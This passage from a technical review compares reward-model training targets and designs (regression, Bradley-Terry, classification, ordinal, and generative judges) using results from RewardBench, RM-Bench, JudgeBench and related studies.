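The best regression model and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch differ by 0.3 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the target matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the annotation. The data support at least the claim that the target matters little, since the sampling error of one overall score is roughly half a point, judging by the number of test items. The selection procedure adds more uncertainty, because for each row Wang and colleagues tried three learning rates, tested up to four saved versions of each model and reported the one with the highest RewardBench score. Choosing the best of up to twelve scores would inflate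 the result of an unstable method more than that of a stable one.

The six models differ more in individual categories than in their average scores. The regular Bradley-Terry model is the best on Reasoning and the worst on Safety.

The order of training matters when developers combine the two targets. Starting the Bradley-Terry model from the regression model raised the score to 93.7, but starting the regression model from the Bradley-Terry model gave 92.2, worse than regression alone. The Bradley-Terry model's scores on RewardBench ran from about −35 to 5, while helpfulness ratings run from 0 to 4, so regression training that started from that model began with very large errors.

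The gain behind the 93.7 appears to come from the new preference annotations rather than from combining the two losses. When Wang and colleagues converted the original ratings into pairs and used those for the second stage, the score was 92.9, no better than the regression model it started from. Cleaning the labels also mattered more than choosing between the two best targets. Putting back the 10% of pairs on which annotators disagreed widely lowered the combined model's score by one point.

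### What the policies gained

Wang and colleagues' best reward model scored 94.1. They made it from the 93.7 model using ExPO, which moves the weights further in the direction the second stage had moved them. They then used it to train two policies from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, one with PPO and one with REINFORCE. REINFORCE, like GRPO, needs no value model. Their version compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other three responses to the same prompt.

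Arena Hard is a set of 500 difficult user questions on which GPT-4 Turbo compares the policy's answers with those of an older GPT-4. The policy's win rate rose from 55.7% to 85.0% with REINFORCE but only to 58.6% with PPO. Both runs used the same reward model, so the 26-point gap comes from the choice of algorithm and its settings. Answers also grew longer under REINFORCE, from about 1,730 characters to 2,200 on another benchmark, and a language model judged every comparison. But the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which corrects for length, also rose from 38.1 to 57.6. This suggests that length doesn't explain all of the gain.

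We can't tell from these runs which target trains the better policy, because Wang and colleagues never ran a regression model and a matched Bradley-Terry model through the same algorithm. The closest comparison is a PPO run with an older regression model. That policy finished at 49.3% on Arena Hard, below its starting score and 9 points below the run with the combined reward model. But the older reward model was built on Llama 3 70B and trained without preference labels, so the two reward models differ in base model and training data as well as target.

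DPO offers a cleaner test of the loss formulas because it trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model. Regular, margin and scaled DPO scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, with confidence intervals of nearly three points either side. The three are practically tied, though Wang and colleagues prefer the scaled version because of a third benchmark. The labels again made a visible difference, with regular DPO scoring 47.7 on Arena Hard and 32.6 on AlpacaEval when trained on converted ratings, compared with 52.8 and 40.4 on the purpose-made preferences.

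### Forty smaller backbones

The results differ for smaller models. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) built two reward models from each of 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters. They trained one by regression on the five HelpSteer2 ratings and the other with the regular Bradley-Terry loss on HelpSteer2-Preference.

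Regression won on 37 of the 40 backbones, by about 13 points on average. These are some of the RewardBench scores.

| Backbone | Regression | Bradley-Terry | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 88.1 | 72.3 | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.5 | 76.1 | 10.4 |
| Falcon3 10B | 85.9 | 57.7 | 28.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.2 | 68.7 | 14.5 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 78.9 | 54.5 | 24.4 |
| Phi-3 small | 72.4 | 74.1 | −1.7 |
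| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 59.0 | 61.6 | −2.6 |

Some of these Bradley-Terry models hardly learned anything. The one built on Falcon3 7B scored 50.6% on Chat, the easiest category, while the regression model with the same backbone scored 96.6%. Ahrabian and colleagues report much more overfitting and instability with the Bradley-Terry loss than with regression, and they recommend regression wherever suitable ratings exist.

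### Can both results be right?

Wang and colleagues used models seven times as large as the biggest of these. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that the gap narrows as backbones get stronger and might close at 70 billion parameters, but their scores only weakly support this. The average gap is about 5 points for the 12 backbones below 3 billion parameters and about 16 points for the 28 larger ones. The smallest backbones make poor reward models with either target, which leaves little room for a gap. Gemma 2 9B, one of the strongest backbones, has an above-average gap. If the gap does close, it closes between 10 and 70 billion parameters, where neither study has data.

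The missing preference strengths explain a little of the difference. Ahrabian and colleagues used only the direction of each preference. At 70 billion parameters, the loss that does this trailed the best regression model by 1.5 points, while scaled Bradley-Terry trailed it by 0.3. So ignoring strength might lower the score by a point or so, unless the effect is much larger in small models.

Both studies trained Bradley-Terry models on the same filtered pairs, so the exclusion of ties does not explain why their results differ. It does put Bradley-Terry at a disadvantage in both studies, and the lost data may hurt a small model more. One pass over 6,766 pairs at the batch size Ahrabian and colleagues used gives roughly 106 updates. Two passes over some 20,000 rated responses give about 600, and each response has five ratings to learn from.

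The studies also chose their final models differently. Ahrabian and colleagues picked the saved version that did best on validation data. Their preference validation set holds only 352 pairs, so accuracy measured on it is uncertain by more than two points, and an unstable Bradley-Terry run could easily leave them with a bad version. Wang and colleagues chose on RewardBench itself, which would have avoided this problem.

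The Bradley-Terry loss can train a good small reward model. One of the 8-billion-parameter models that Malik and colleagues trained with it on other preference data scored 88.9 on RewardBench, far above the 68.7 that Ahrabian and colleagues got from Llama 3.1 8B. The most plausible explanation is that ratings are an easier target to learn from when the dataset is small and the backbone is weak, and that this advantage shrinks with more data or a stronger backbone. This is an inference from separate experiments, since neither study varied the amount of data and the size of the backbone together.

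### Ordinary classification in place of Bradley-Terry

Best-of-N sampling only needs the best response to get the highest score, so the size of the gaps between scores doesn't matter. From this, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, which makes the Bradley-Terry loss one option among several.

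Their alternative takes the pairs apart. Every chosen response becomes an example labelled "won" and every rejected response an example labelled "lost", and an ordinary classifier learns to tell the two groups apart. The classifier's raw score, before the logistic function turns it into a probability, serves as the reward. With the usual logistic loss, one pair contributes

$$\mathcal{L}_{clf} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)\big) - \log\big(1-\sigma(r(x,y_r))\big)$$

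For any two scores, the classification loss is at least as large as the Bradley-Terry loss, so a model that makes it small also makes the Bradley-Terry loss small. But the classification loss depends on the scores themselves, not only on the gap between them. With scores of 1.9 and 0.7, the Bradley-Terry loss is 0.26 and the classification loss is 1.24. Subtracting 1.3 from both scores gives 0.6 and −0.6, which leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged and lowers the classification loss to 0.88. Classification therefore gives the scores a fixed zero, the point at which a response is as likely to win as to lose. The drawback is that a good response that lost to a better one gets the same label as a terrible one.

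Sun and colleagues compared Bradley-Terry and classification in more than 12,000 runs, using responses from Gemma and Llama 3 models to prompts from two Anthropic datasets. A gold reward model labeled the data in place of human annotators, with errors added on purpose. They measured how much best-of-500 sampling with each trained reward model raised the gold score. Classification did better in general, including when they varied the number of annotations from 5,000 to 40,000. It also lost less as labels became noisier, though Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong.

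Real preference data probably contain more errors than that. If every pair had one right answer and annotators made independent mistakes, the 72.6% agreement among Ouyang and colleagues' contractors would mean that each was wrong on about 16% of pairs. The noise in the experiment also followed the logistic curve that Bradley-Terry assumes, with errors becoming more common as the two responses came closer in quality.

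Still, this is weak evidence about full-size reward models. Sun and colleagues converted each prompt and response into an embedding, a fixed list of numbers, and trained a small neural network or a set of decision trees on it instead of training a language model to judge. Fine-tuning a whole backbone also changes how the model represents the text, so a loss that suits a small classifier may behave differently in that setting. Bradley-Terry's instability in small backbones could even make replacing it more useful, but this experiment did not test that.

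The argument about order also doesn't extend to reinforcement learning. GRPO responds to the spacing of rewards within a group, so two reward models with identical rankings can train different policies. If four responses score 3, 2, 1 and 0, their advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and the second-best response becomes more likely. Exponentiating each score preserves the order but changes the advantages to 1.65, −0.05, −0.68 and −0.91, so the second-best response becomes slightly less likely.

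### Predicting a distribution over ratings

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a target that borrows from both sides. The model reads one response and assigns probabilities to the ratings 1 to 9, using the backbone's own vocabulary layer instead of a new output layer. Training needs only preference pairs. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a rating drawn for the chosen response exceeds a rating drawn for the rejected one:

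$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} p(s \mid x, y_c) \sum_{t=1}^{s-1} p(t \mid x, y_r)$$

Suppose the model gives the chosen response a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 5, and gives the rejected response equal chances of a 6 and a 5. A tie at 5 counts as a failure, so the chosen response wins only when it draws the 8, and $P$ is 0.6. Developers use each response's average rating as its reward, here 6.8 for the chosen response and 5.5 for the rejected one. The spread of probabilities also shows how uncertain the model is, which a single Bradley-Terry score does not.

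The paper's main comparisons are between these models and others with different backbones and data. In one properly matched ablation, on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the standard Bradley-Terry loss scored 1.1% to 2.1% lower on every benchmark tested. The way the distribution was turned into a score had a much larger effect. Taking the most probable rating instead of the average lowered scores by 8.7% to 17.5%, mainly because so many responses then tied.

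A second comparison used Qwen2.5 7B and 31,000 role-play examples. On pairs of role-play responses, the Bradley-Terry model was right 70.4% of the time, a version with a margin 71.0%, and the ordinal model 71.3%. After the researchers added an equal amount of general preference data, the figures were 73.8%, 75.3% and 74.4%, so the margin version overtook the ordinal one. The extra data improved each model by at least 3.1 points, while the gap between the best and worst of the three was at most 1.5 points. A further variant reached 75.8%, but it also learned from labels marking responses as good, normal or bad, which the plain Bradley-Terry model did not have. None of these experiments used the reward models to train a policy.

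### The target beside the backbone

In Wang and colleagues' results, models trained from scratch with the best and worst targets differ by 1.5 points. Changing the backbone made a larger difference. An older NVIDIA reward model, trained by regression on HelpSteer2 with Llama 3 70B as its backbone, scored 88.8, while regression on the same dataset's five ratings with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 92.4. Smaller changes in training may account for part of this 3.6-point difference.

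For the smaller models, the two effects are of similar size. Among backbones with at least 6 billion parameters, Ahrabian and colleagues' regression scores range from 72.2 to 88.1 and their Bradley-Terry scores from 54.5 to 76.1. Replacing a Llama 3 backbone with the best alternative of similar size improved the score by 3% to 14%. How the backbone was trained also mattered. A regression model scored 72.9 on plain Llama 3.1 8B and 84.2 on a version that Ai2 had fine-tuned on example answers. The score fell to 80.2 when Ai2 had trained that version further with preference and reinforcement learning.

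A developer also can't choose the backbone before the training target, at least with a dataset this small, because a backbone's rank can change with the target. Falcon3 10B was the third-best of the 40 backbones under regression but among the ten worst under Bradley-Terry.

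## Same data, different output: scalar scores against generated verdicts

Unlike a scalar reward model, a generative judge usually reads both responses together, answers with a word instead of a number, and may write out reasoning first. Any of these differences could change accuracy, and most published comparisons change two or three of them at once.

Several studies have trained scalar reward models and generative judges on the same preferences. When the test pairs resemble the training data, a judge that outputs only a label does about as well as a scalar model, or slightly worse. On other benchmarks, the judge often scores one to six points higher. Reasoning before the verdict has raised accuracy further on mathematics and code, but lowered it on short stories.

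### One backbone, four designs

*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) came closest to testing these changes one at a time. It compared three kinds of model, all built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct: a scalar model with the Bradley-Terry loss; PairRM, the joint pairwise design that Jiang and colleagues published in 2023; and generative judges, some answer-only and some thinking.

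One set of models was trained on UltraFeedback, which has 61,000 pairs of responses to general instructions. GPT-4 labeled the pairs (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *HelpSteer3-Preference*), so accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs measures agreement with GPT-4. Another set was trained on UltraInteract, which contains multi-step problems in mathematics, code and logic. Mahan and colleagues tested each model on held-out pairs from its own training dataset and on RewardBench.

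The answer-only judge learned by supervised fine-tuning on the correct label. The thinking judges also needed examples of reasoning, which Mahan and colleagues produced in three ways:

- **STaR-SFT.** The model reasons about each pair and gives a verdict. Mahan and colleagues keep the reasoning that led to a correct verdict, fine-tune the model on it, and repeat.
- **STaR-DPO.** They also keep the reasoning that led to wrong verdicts, then use DPO to make the successful reasoning more likely than the failed reasoning.
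- **STaR-Rationalizer.** The model sees the correct verdict and writes a justification for it. It then learns to produce both the justification and the verdict without seeing the answer.

The table gives the results for UltraFeedback. All the generative scores for trained models come from a majority vote over 32 samples.

| Model | Held-out UltraFeedback | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge, label only | 52.3 | 60.6 |
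| Untrained judge, reasoning first | 67.8 | 75.2 |
| Scalar, Bradley-Terry | 73–74 | below 78.9 |
| Joint pairwise (PairRM) | 73–74 | below 78.9 |
| Answer-only judge | 73–74 | 78.9 |
| Thinking judge, STaR-SFT | 67.4 | 77.1 |
| Thinking judge, STaR-DPO | 73.9 | 81.9 |

Mahan and colleagues also report a RewardBench score of 77.8 for the untrained thinking judge, so STaR-SFT may not have improved the judge at all. STaR-SFT trains the model only on cases it already gets right. STaR did just as little for Raychev and colleagues' judge.

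### Reading both responses together

The scalar model and PairRM use the same backbone and the same pairs. The main difference is that PairRM reads both responses at once. This made no visible difference on familiar data, where both models and the answer-only judge scored 73–74% on UltraFeedback and about 94% on UltraInteract. However, a shared ceiling could be hiding a real difference. If a model of this size can predict only about 74% of GPT-4's choices on UltraFeedback, no design can do better.

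On RewardBench, the answer-only judge beat both of them. Its lead over PairRM probably comes from something it keeps, such as the backbone's vocabulary layer or the written instructions. The lead can't come from reading the responses together, because PairRM does that too.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) found that a robot-video model ranked single videos better in unfamiliar scenes when it was also trained to read two videos together and pick the better one. The rank correlation rose from 0.31 to 0.54. The extra task added comparison labels as well as joint reading, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of joint reading either.

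### A label instead of a score

The loss function is not what separates an answer-only judge from a scalar model. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, show this while studying label smoothing, a technique that trains a model to put a little probability on the wrong answer so that it doesn't become overconfident. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the judge's raw scores (logits) for the correct label and the wrong one, and let $\epsilon$ be the share of probability that goes to the wrong label. If the judge can choose only between the two labels, its loss is

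$$\mathcal{L}_{ls} = -(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(\Delta) - \epsilon\log\sigma(-\Delta) = -\log\sigma(\Delta) + \epsilon\Delta$$

The last step uses $\log\sigma(-\Delta) = \log\sigma(\Delta) - \Delta$ and gives the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty that grows with the gap. Without smoothing, widening the gap always lowers the loss. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the value Wang, Gan and colleagues used, the loss is 0.38 at a gap of 1.2, 0.33 at 2.2 and 0.51 at 5. It is lowest at a gap of about 2.2, where the judge gives the correct label a probability of 90%.

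When $\epsilon$ is zero, only the Bradley-Terry loss is left, so the loss has the same form for both designs. A scalar model computes each score from one response, while a judge computes each logit from both responses. Any difference in performance on the same data must therefore come from what the model reads, how it is initialized or how it produces its answer.

Wang, Gan and colleagues trained scalar and answer-only models on 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a collection of preference data. The answer-only model compares two responses in both orders and averages the resulting probabilities. In the follow-up *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained scalar models and a generative baseline on a million pairs from several sources. These pairs came without written reasons, so the generative baseline appears to be answer-only too. All the models use Llama backbones with 3 or 8 billion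 parameters.

| Training data | Test | Scalar, 8B | Label, 8B | Scalar, 3B | Label, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback | Held-out pairs | 69.3 | 66.8 | 68.3 | 65.3 |
| Unified-Feedback | RewardBench | 74.1 | 80.0 | 72.8 | 78.8 |
| Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | 76.0 | 80.3 | 76.1 | 77.2 |
| Mixed, one million pairs | RM-Bench | 76.0 | 79.2 | 75.6 | 77.1 |
| Mixed, one million pairs | JudgeBench | 74.4 | 76.9 | 73.4 | 76.6 |

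HHH-Alignment tests whether a model prefers helpful, honest and harmless answers. RM-Bench uses pairs whose responses may differ by a single word, and JudgeBench pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one.

The judges score lower than the scalar models on held-out pairs but higher on all the other tests. The held-out set has only 1,000 pairs, so each score on it is uncertain by about 1.5 points, but the judges score lower there with both backbones. Wang, Gan and colleagues suggest that the scalar model overfits because its training signal is strong and simple, while the judge's longer and more varied input makes the task noisier and forces the judge to generalise.

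Another of their results fits this explanation. Adding a language-modelling loss, which should limit how far training changes the backbone, raised the 8-billion-parameter scalar model's RewardBench score from 74.1 to 77.4, closing more than half of the gap. But it lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's score from 72.8 to 71.2, so the evidence is mixed.

The 80.0 on RewardBench here and STaR-DPO's 81.9 are both well below the score of Malik and colleagues' scalar model, which is the same size but was trained on different data. Training data can therefore matter more than whether the model outputs a score or a label.

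The full GRAM system scored 85.1 on RewardBench with the 8-billion-parameter backbone, 11 points above the scalar baseline. Switching from a scalar score to a generated label accounts for 5.9 of those points. The other 5.1 come from label smoothing and an extra training stage, in which the model learns to generate pairs of responses to a prompt without labels for which is better. Smoothing alone added 0.7 points to the generative baseline. The comparison includes no scalar model with the extra stage, so it doesn't show whether a scalar model would have gained as much.

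The label's advantage disappears in creative writing. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) pairs stories that Reddit users wrote for the same prompt and counts the one with more upvotes as better. It keeps only pairs with a clear gap in votes in which the winning story was posted later, since older stories have had more time to collect votes. It also balances the lengths, because the longer story won in 65% of pairs before that step.

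After training on 43,827 of these pairs, the best scalar model and the best answer-only judge both agreed with the votes on 78% of 2,480 newer pairs. The scalar model used an 8-billion-parameter Llama backbone, and the judge used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen backbone. The judges did almost as well with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, but the small scalar models' scores depended heavily on the backbone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model Fein and colleagues tested without training it on the pairs, scored 73%.

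Each judge saw every pair once, with the two responses in random order. *EnGRICH* (2026), a study of judges trained with human critiques, instead tests every LitBench pair in both orders and averages the accuracy, which is the usual way to correct for position bias.

### Writing the reasoning first

In Mahan and colleagues' UltraFeedback experiment, STaR-DPO beat the answer-only judge by three points on RewardBench. Most of that lead came from the Safety category, where STaR-DPO scored 91.0 and the best model without reasoning, PairRM, scored 81.8. Safety counts for a quarter of the overall score, so it accounts for at least 2.3 of the three points.

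Voting may account for as much of the lead as reasoning does. Mahan and colleagues found that a majority vote over 32 samples added 3.8 points on RewardBench. If that figure is for STaR-DPO, as it seems to be, a single sample would score about 78%, slightly below the answer-only judge.

One example shows what the training changed. A user asks for two animals that live in the ocean. One answer names a dolphin and a shark, and the other names sharks, whales and dolphins. The untrained judge preferred the longer answer for its detail. The verdict from the judge trained with STaR-DPO also mentioned the short answer's lack of detail, but favored it because the user had asked for two animals.

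Reasoning made a much larger difference when the training data came from UltraInteract. On held-out pairs, STaR-DPO scored 90.2, up from 68.8 before training but still below the 94 or so of the models without reasoning. On RewardBench's Reasoning category, the order reversed:

| Model trained on UltraInteract | RewardBench Reasoning |
|---|---|
| Thinking judge, STaR-DPO | 87.2 |
| Untrained judge, reasoning first | 76.6 |
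| Answer-only judge | 70.8 |
| Scalar, Bradley-Terry | below 50 |

A model scores below chance only if it has learned something that misleads it on the new items, and formatting is one candidate. Wang, Zeng and colleagues note that in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct solution puts its final answer in a box, while the incorrect one puts it after a heading. A scalar model that had learned the opposite pattern from its training data would fail on these items without being bad at mathematics. Nobody has confirmed this explanation, but it is a reason not to attribute the whole gap of more than 37 points to reasoning ability.

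A judge's performance also depends on the source of the reasoning it trains on. STaR-Rationalizer matched STaR-DPO on held-out pairs but did worse than the untrained judge on RewardBench. Mahan and colleagues suspect that the justifications it trained on differ from what the model would write unprompted, so on unfamiliar items it produces reasoning unlike anything in its training. A judge trained entirely on GPT-4's reasoning scored 62.6 on UltraFeedback and 70.5 on RewardBench, compared with 71.7 and 78.3 for a judge that used GPT-4's reasoning only in the first round and then learned from its own.

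Fein and colleagues trained a thinking judge of creative writing on explanations from GPT-4.1, and its accuracy on LitBench was 72%, against 78% without reasoning. Larger versions reached 74%. They conclude that step-by-step reasoning adds noise when a model judges stories. But GPT-4.1 agreed with the votes on only 70% of pairs, and Mahan and colleagues got poor results from imitating another model's reasoning. Raychev and colleagues, too, got much better results from GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. LitBench shows that training on another model's explanations can make a judge worse at predicting upvotes, but a judge that learned to reason through reinforcement learning might do better.

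Fein and colleagues also checked which features of untrained judges' explanations went with correct verdicts. Verdicts were correct more often, by 14.8%, when the explanation discussed the plot, but most other features made little difference.

GRAM-R² is the most successful of these thinking judges, and also the hardest to interpret. Wang, Mu and colleagues built it in stages:

1. They trained a separate 14-billion-parameter model to explain a known verdict, using 40,500 examples with human-written feedback.
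2. That model wrote explanations for the million labelled pairs, and the judge learned from the result.
3. The judge labelled 1.5 million new pairs in three rounds. The separate model explained those labels, and the judge trained on them after each round.
4. The judge trained once more on the human-written examples.

With the 8-billion-parameter backbone, GRAM-R² scored 85.7 on RM-Bench and 81.0 on JudgeBench, compared with 79.2 and 76.9 for the generative baseline. The gains of 6.5 and 4.1 points combine the effects of reasoning, a larger helper model, human explanations and 1.5 million additional pairs. On RM-Bench, the mathematics score rose by 8.7 points and the chat score by only 1.2, as one would expect if working through a solution were the main benefit.

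On JudgeBench's knowledge questions, the small models that Wang, Mu and colleagues trained, including the scalar ones, score between 86 and 93, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, scores 59.1. A 3-billion-parameter scalar model is unlikely to know that much more, so something in the training data or the test procedure may favour the small models.

### HelpSteer3 and the change of backbone

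NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset allows a comparison at a larger scale, with 40,476 human-judged pairs covering general questions, science, code and 13 languages other than English. Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained scalar models on it with the scaled Bradley-Terry loss, starting from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They used reinforcement learning to train generative models to write a critique and then a score.

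The generative recipe failed on the same Llama model. The researchers concluded that the backbone has to be able to reason before it responds, and switched to Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, a related reasoning model. The models in the table are therefore matched by training data but differ in backbone, size and training method as well as output.

| Training data | RM-Bench: scalar | Generative | Generative, 32 votes | JudgeBench: scalar | Generative | Generative, 32 votes |
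|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of HelpSteer3 | 78.5 | 82.7 | 84.0 | 68.9 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| English parts | 79.9 | 82.8 | 84.1 | 73.7 | 73.4 | 77.1 |
| Multilingual part | 82.4 | 84.2 | 85.5 | 69.4 | 72.3 | 76.3 |
| HelpSteer2 | 77.3 | 81.7 | 83.4 | 68.6 | 72.0 | 75.7 |

With a single judgement, the generative model leads by 1.8 to 4.4 points on RM-Bench. On JudgeBench, the result ranges from a tie to a lead of 6.2 points. The JudgeBench category scores are consistent with a test set of 350 pairs, which would make each overall score uncertain by more than two points.

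These JudgeBench scores are also averaged differently from those in *GRAM-R²*. The generative model in the first row scores 75.1 here, where each pair has equal weight, and 77.2 in *GRAM-R²*, which takes the plain average of the four categories.

On RM-Bench, the generative model's lead comes from mathematics and code. Trained on all of HelpSteer3, it scored 91.4 on mathematics and 75.0 on code, against 82.7 and 66.1 for the scalar model. The two were nearly tied on Chat, at 73.7 and 73.6, and the scalar model was slightly ahead on Safety. When both were trained on only the multilingual part of HelpSteer3, the scalar model led on Chat by nine points, 86.2 to 77.2.

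Much of the generative models' advantage in mathematics probably comes from the backbone. They scored between 91.2 and 92.7 whichever of the four datasets they were trained on, including the much smaller HelpSteer2, while scalar models trained on the same datasets scored between 74.1 and 84.5. If the generative models had learned to check solutions from the preference data, their scores should have varied more with the dataset. A scalar model built on the same 49-billion-parameter backbone would show how much of the lead comes from generating a critique, but Wang, Zeng and colleagues' comparison doesn't include one.

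By one estimate, a generative judgement takes more than 100 times as much computation as a scalar one. Averaging 32 judgements raises that to more than 3,200 times, but adds 1.3 to 1.7 points on RM-Bench and 3.5 to 4.0 on JudgeBench.

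## Hard, subtle and adversarial comparisons

RM-Bench and JudgeBench, where trained judges did well in the same-data experiments, consist mostly of pairs of otherwise similar responses, one right and one wrong. The best design depends on what makes a pair hard. Reasoning models lead when the judge has to work out the answer. When the only difficulty is misleading style, scalar models trained on large, carefully selected datasets are about as reliable as the best general-purpose judges. Generative judges also do much better when they compare responses than when they grade them one at a time.

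### How RM-Bench crosses errors with style

In many earlier benchmarks, a strong language model wrote the better response and a weak one the worse, so a reward model could score well by recognising the strong model's style. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) removed most of this clue by having GPT-4o write both responses in nearly every category. For factual chat questions, they induced GPT-4o to put errors into a good answer, and people checked that the original was right and the altered copy wrong. For mathematics and code, they sampled many answers to each problem and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. Of the safety prompts, 157 only sound dangerous, and the wrong response is a needless refusal. The other 284 are harmful requests, which the right response refuses.

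The errors can be as small as one word. One correct answer explains that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong version changes "superposition" to "entanglement". A scalar model with 8 billion parameters gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. It gave 4.66 to a longer wrong answer that added a remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics.

Each response also comes in three styles. GPT-4o's usual output is detailed and uses Markdown, the markup for headings and bullet points. Liu, Yao and colleagues had it strip out the Markdown to make a second version and summarise the result to make a third. The correct chat answers average 423, 351 and 40 tokens in these three styles. Pairing every correct version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons for each of the 1,327 prompts:

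| Correct response | Wrong response: short | Wrong response: detailed | Wrong response: detailed, with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed, with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Style favours the correct response in the easy cells and the wrong one in the hard cells. The next table shows scores for some of the models available in 2024.

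| Model | Design | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 3.1 8B | Scalar | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| URM, Llama 3.1 8B | Scalar | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 | 70.0 |
| Nemotron-4 340B Reward | Scalar, several ratings | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| BTRM, Qwen2 7B | Scalar | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 |
| SOLAR 10.7B Instruct | Chat model used as a scorer | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

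The model that performs best on average does worse than chance on the hard comparisons. Its accuracy on them was 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code, so a policy trained on its scores could learn to produce long, wrong solutions instead of short, correct ones.

A reward model whose scores didn't depend on style would have about the same accuracy in all three columns. SOLAR has the highest hard accuracy of the 20 best models, but it does worse on the easy comparisons, which suggests that it scores short or plain answers higher. The gap between easy and hard accuracy is therefore a better measure of style bias than hard accuracy alone.

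One proposed remedy is to rate several qualities separately, so that length doesn't affect the correctness score. Nemotron-4 340B Reward rates correctness and verbosity separately. Its correctness ratings clearly separated right responses from wrong ones only in the safety category. In mathematics and code, the ratings of right and wrong responses overlapped heavily.

Liu, Yao and colleagues also tested a scalar design that needs no separate reward model. A policy trained with DPO can score a response by how much more probable the response became during training:

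$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}$$

They compared this score with ordinary scalar models trained on the same four preference datasets, using the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 as the reference model. The DPO score was 2.0 to 5.3 points more accurate than the scalar model on every dataset. Without the reference model, it was 3.3 to 9.5 points less accurate. This is probably because every extra token lowers a response's total probability, and dividing by the reference probability cancels most of this effect. The best of these DPO models scored 62.1, well below the leading scalar models, which had different backbones and training data.

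### JudgeBench and the value of reasoning

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* from difficult questions with checkable answers. They sampled several responses to each question from GPT-4o, kept the questions it answered correctly only some of the time, and paired a correct response with an incorrect one. They reasoned that a model that can't answer a question consistently will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Using a single model also keeps the style similar within each pair. The benchmark has 350 pairs, of which 154 test knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 mathematics and 42 coding.

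Some correct answers failed the automatic check only because of their formatting, which would have let judges choose between answers by format instead of correctness. Tan and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini check every answer for correctness regardless of format, and removed the answers on which the two checks disagreed.

The scoring rule is stricter for generative judges than for scalar models. A judge compares each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as an error. A judge that guessed independently each time would score 25%, while a scalar model that guessed would score 50%. A judge that scores 50% could be right on 50% to 75% of its individual verdicts, depending on how often its two verdicts on a pair conflict.

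The models in this table date from 2024 and early 2025.

| Model | Design | Overall | Knowledge | Reasoning | Math | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | Generative, reasoning model | 80.9 | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Generative, reasoning model | 73.1 | 59.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 92.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Generative | 64.3 | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4o | Generative | 56.6 | 50.7 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 |
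| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Generative | 40.9 | 38.3 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 33.3 |
| Skywork-Reward, Gemma 2 27B | Scalar | 64.3 | 59.7 | 66.3 | 83.9 | 50.0 |
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 3.1 8B | Scalar | 62.3 | 59.1 | 64.3 | 76.8 | 50.0 |

Reasoning models clearly lead despite the stricter rule. Giving o3-mini more room to reason raised its overall score from 70.6 to 80.9. The lead is widest in coding, where four of the five scalar models score exactly 50%. The pattern was weaker in RewardBench 2's mathematics domain.

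Scalar models did much better than general-purpose models of their own size. Skywork-Reward 8B scored 21 points more than the untrained Llama model of the same size, although part of that gap comes from the scoring rule. The five scalar models scored between 56 and 63 on the knowledge questions, far below the small models from the GRAM-R² experiments. Small size or scalar scoring therefore can't explain the unusually high results of the GRAM-R² models.

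Judging ability roughly tracks problem-solving ability. When Tan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to solve the problems itself, it got 54.6% right, close to its score of 56.6% as a judge. But it was much better at judging than solving in mathematics (75.0% against 58.9%) and much worse in coding (59.5% against 73.8%).

Judges also have particular trouble spotting their own mistakes. When Tan and colleagues built 270 new pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, that model's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. This could matter in training, where the judge and the policy sometimes share a backbone.

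### Newer small models trained on the same data

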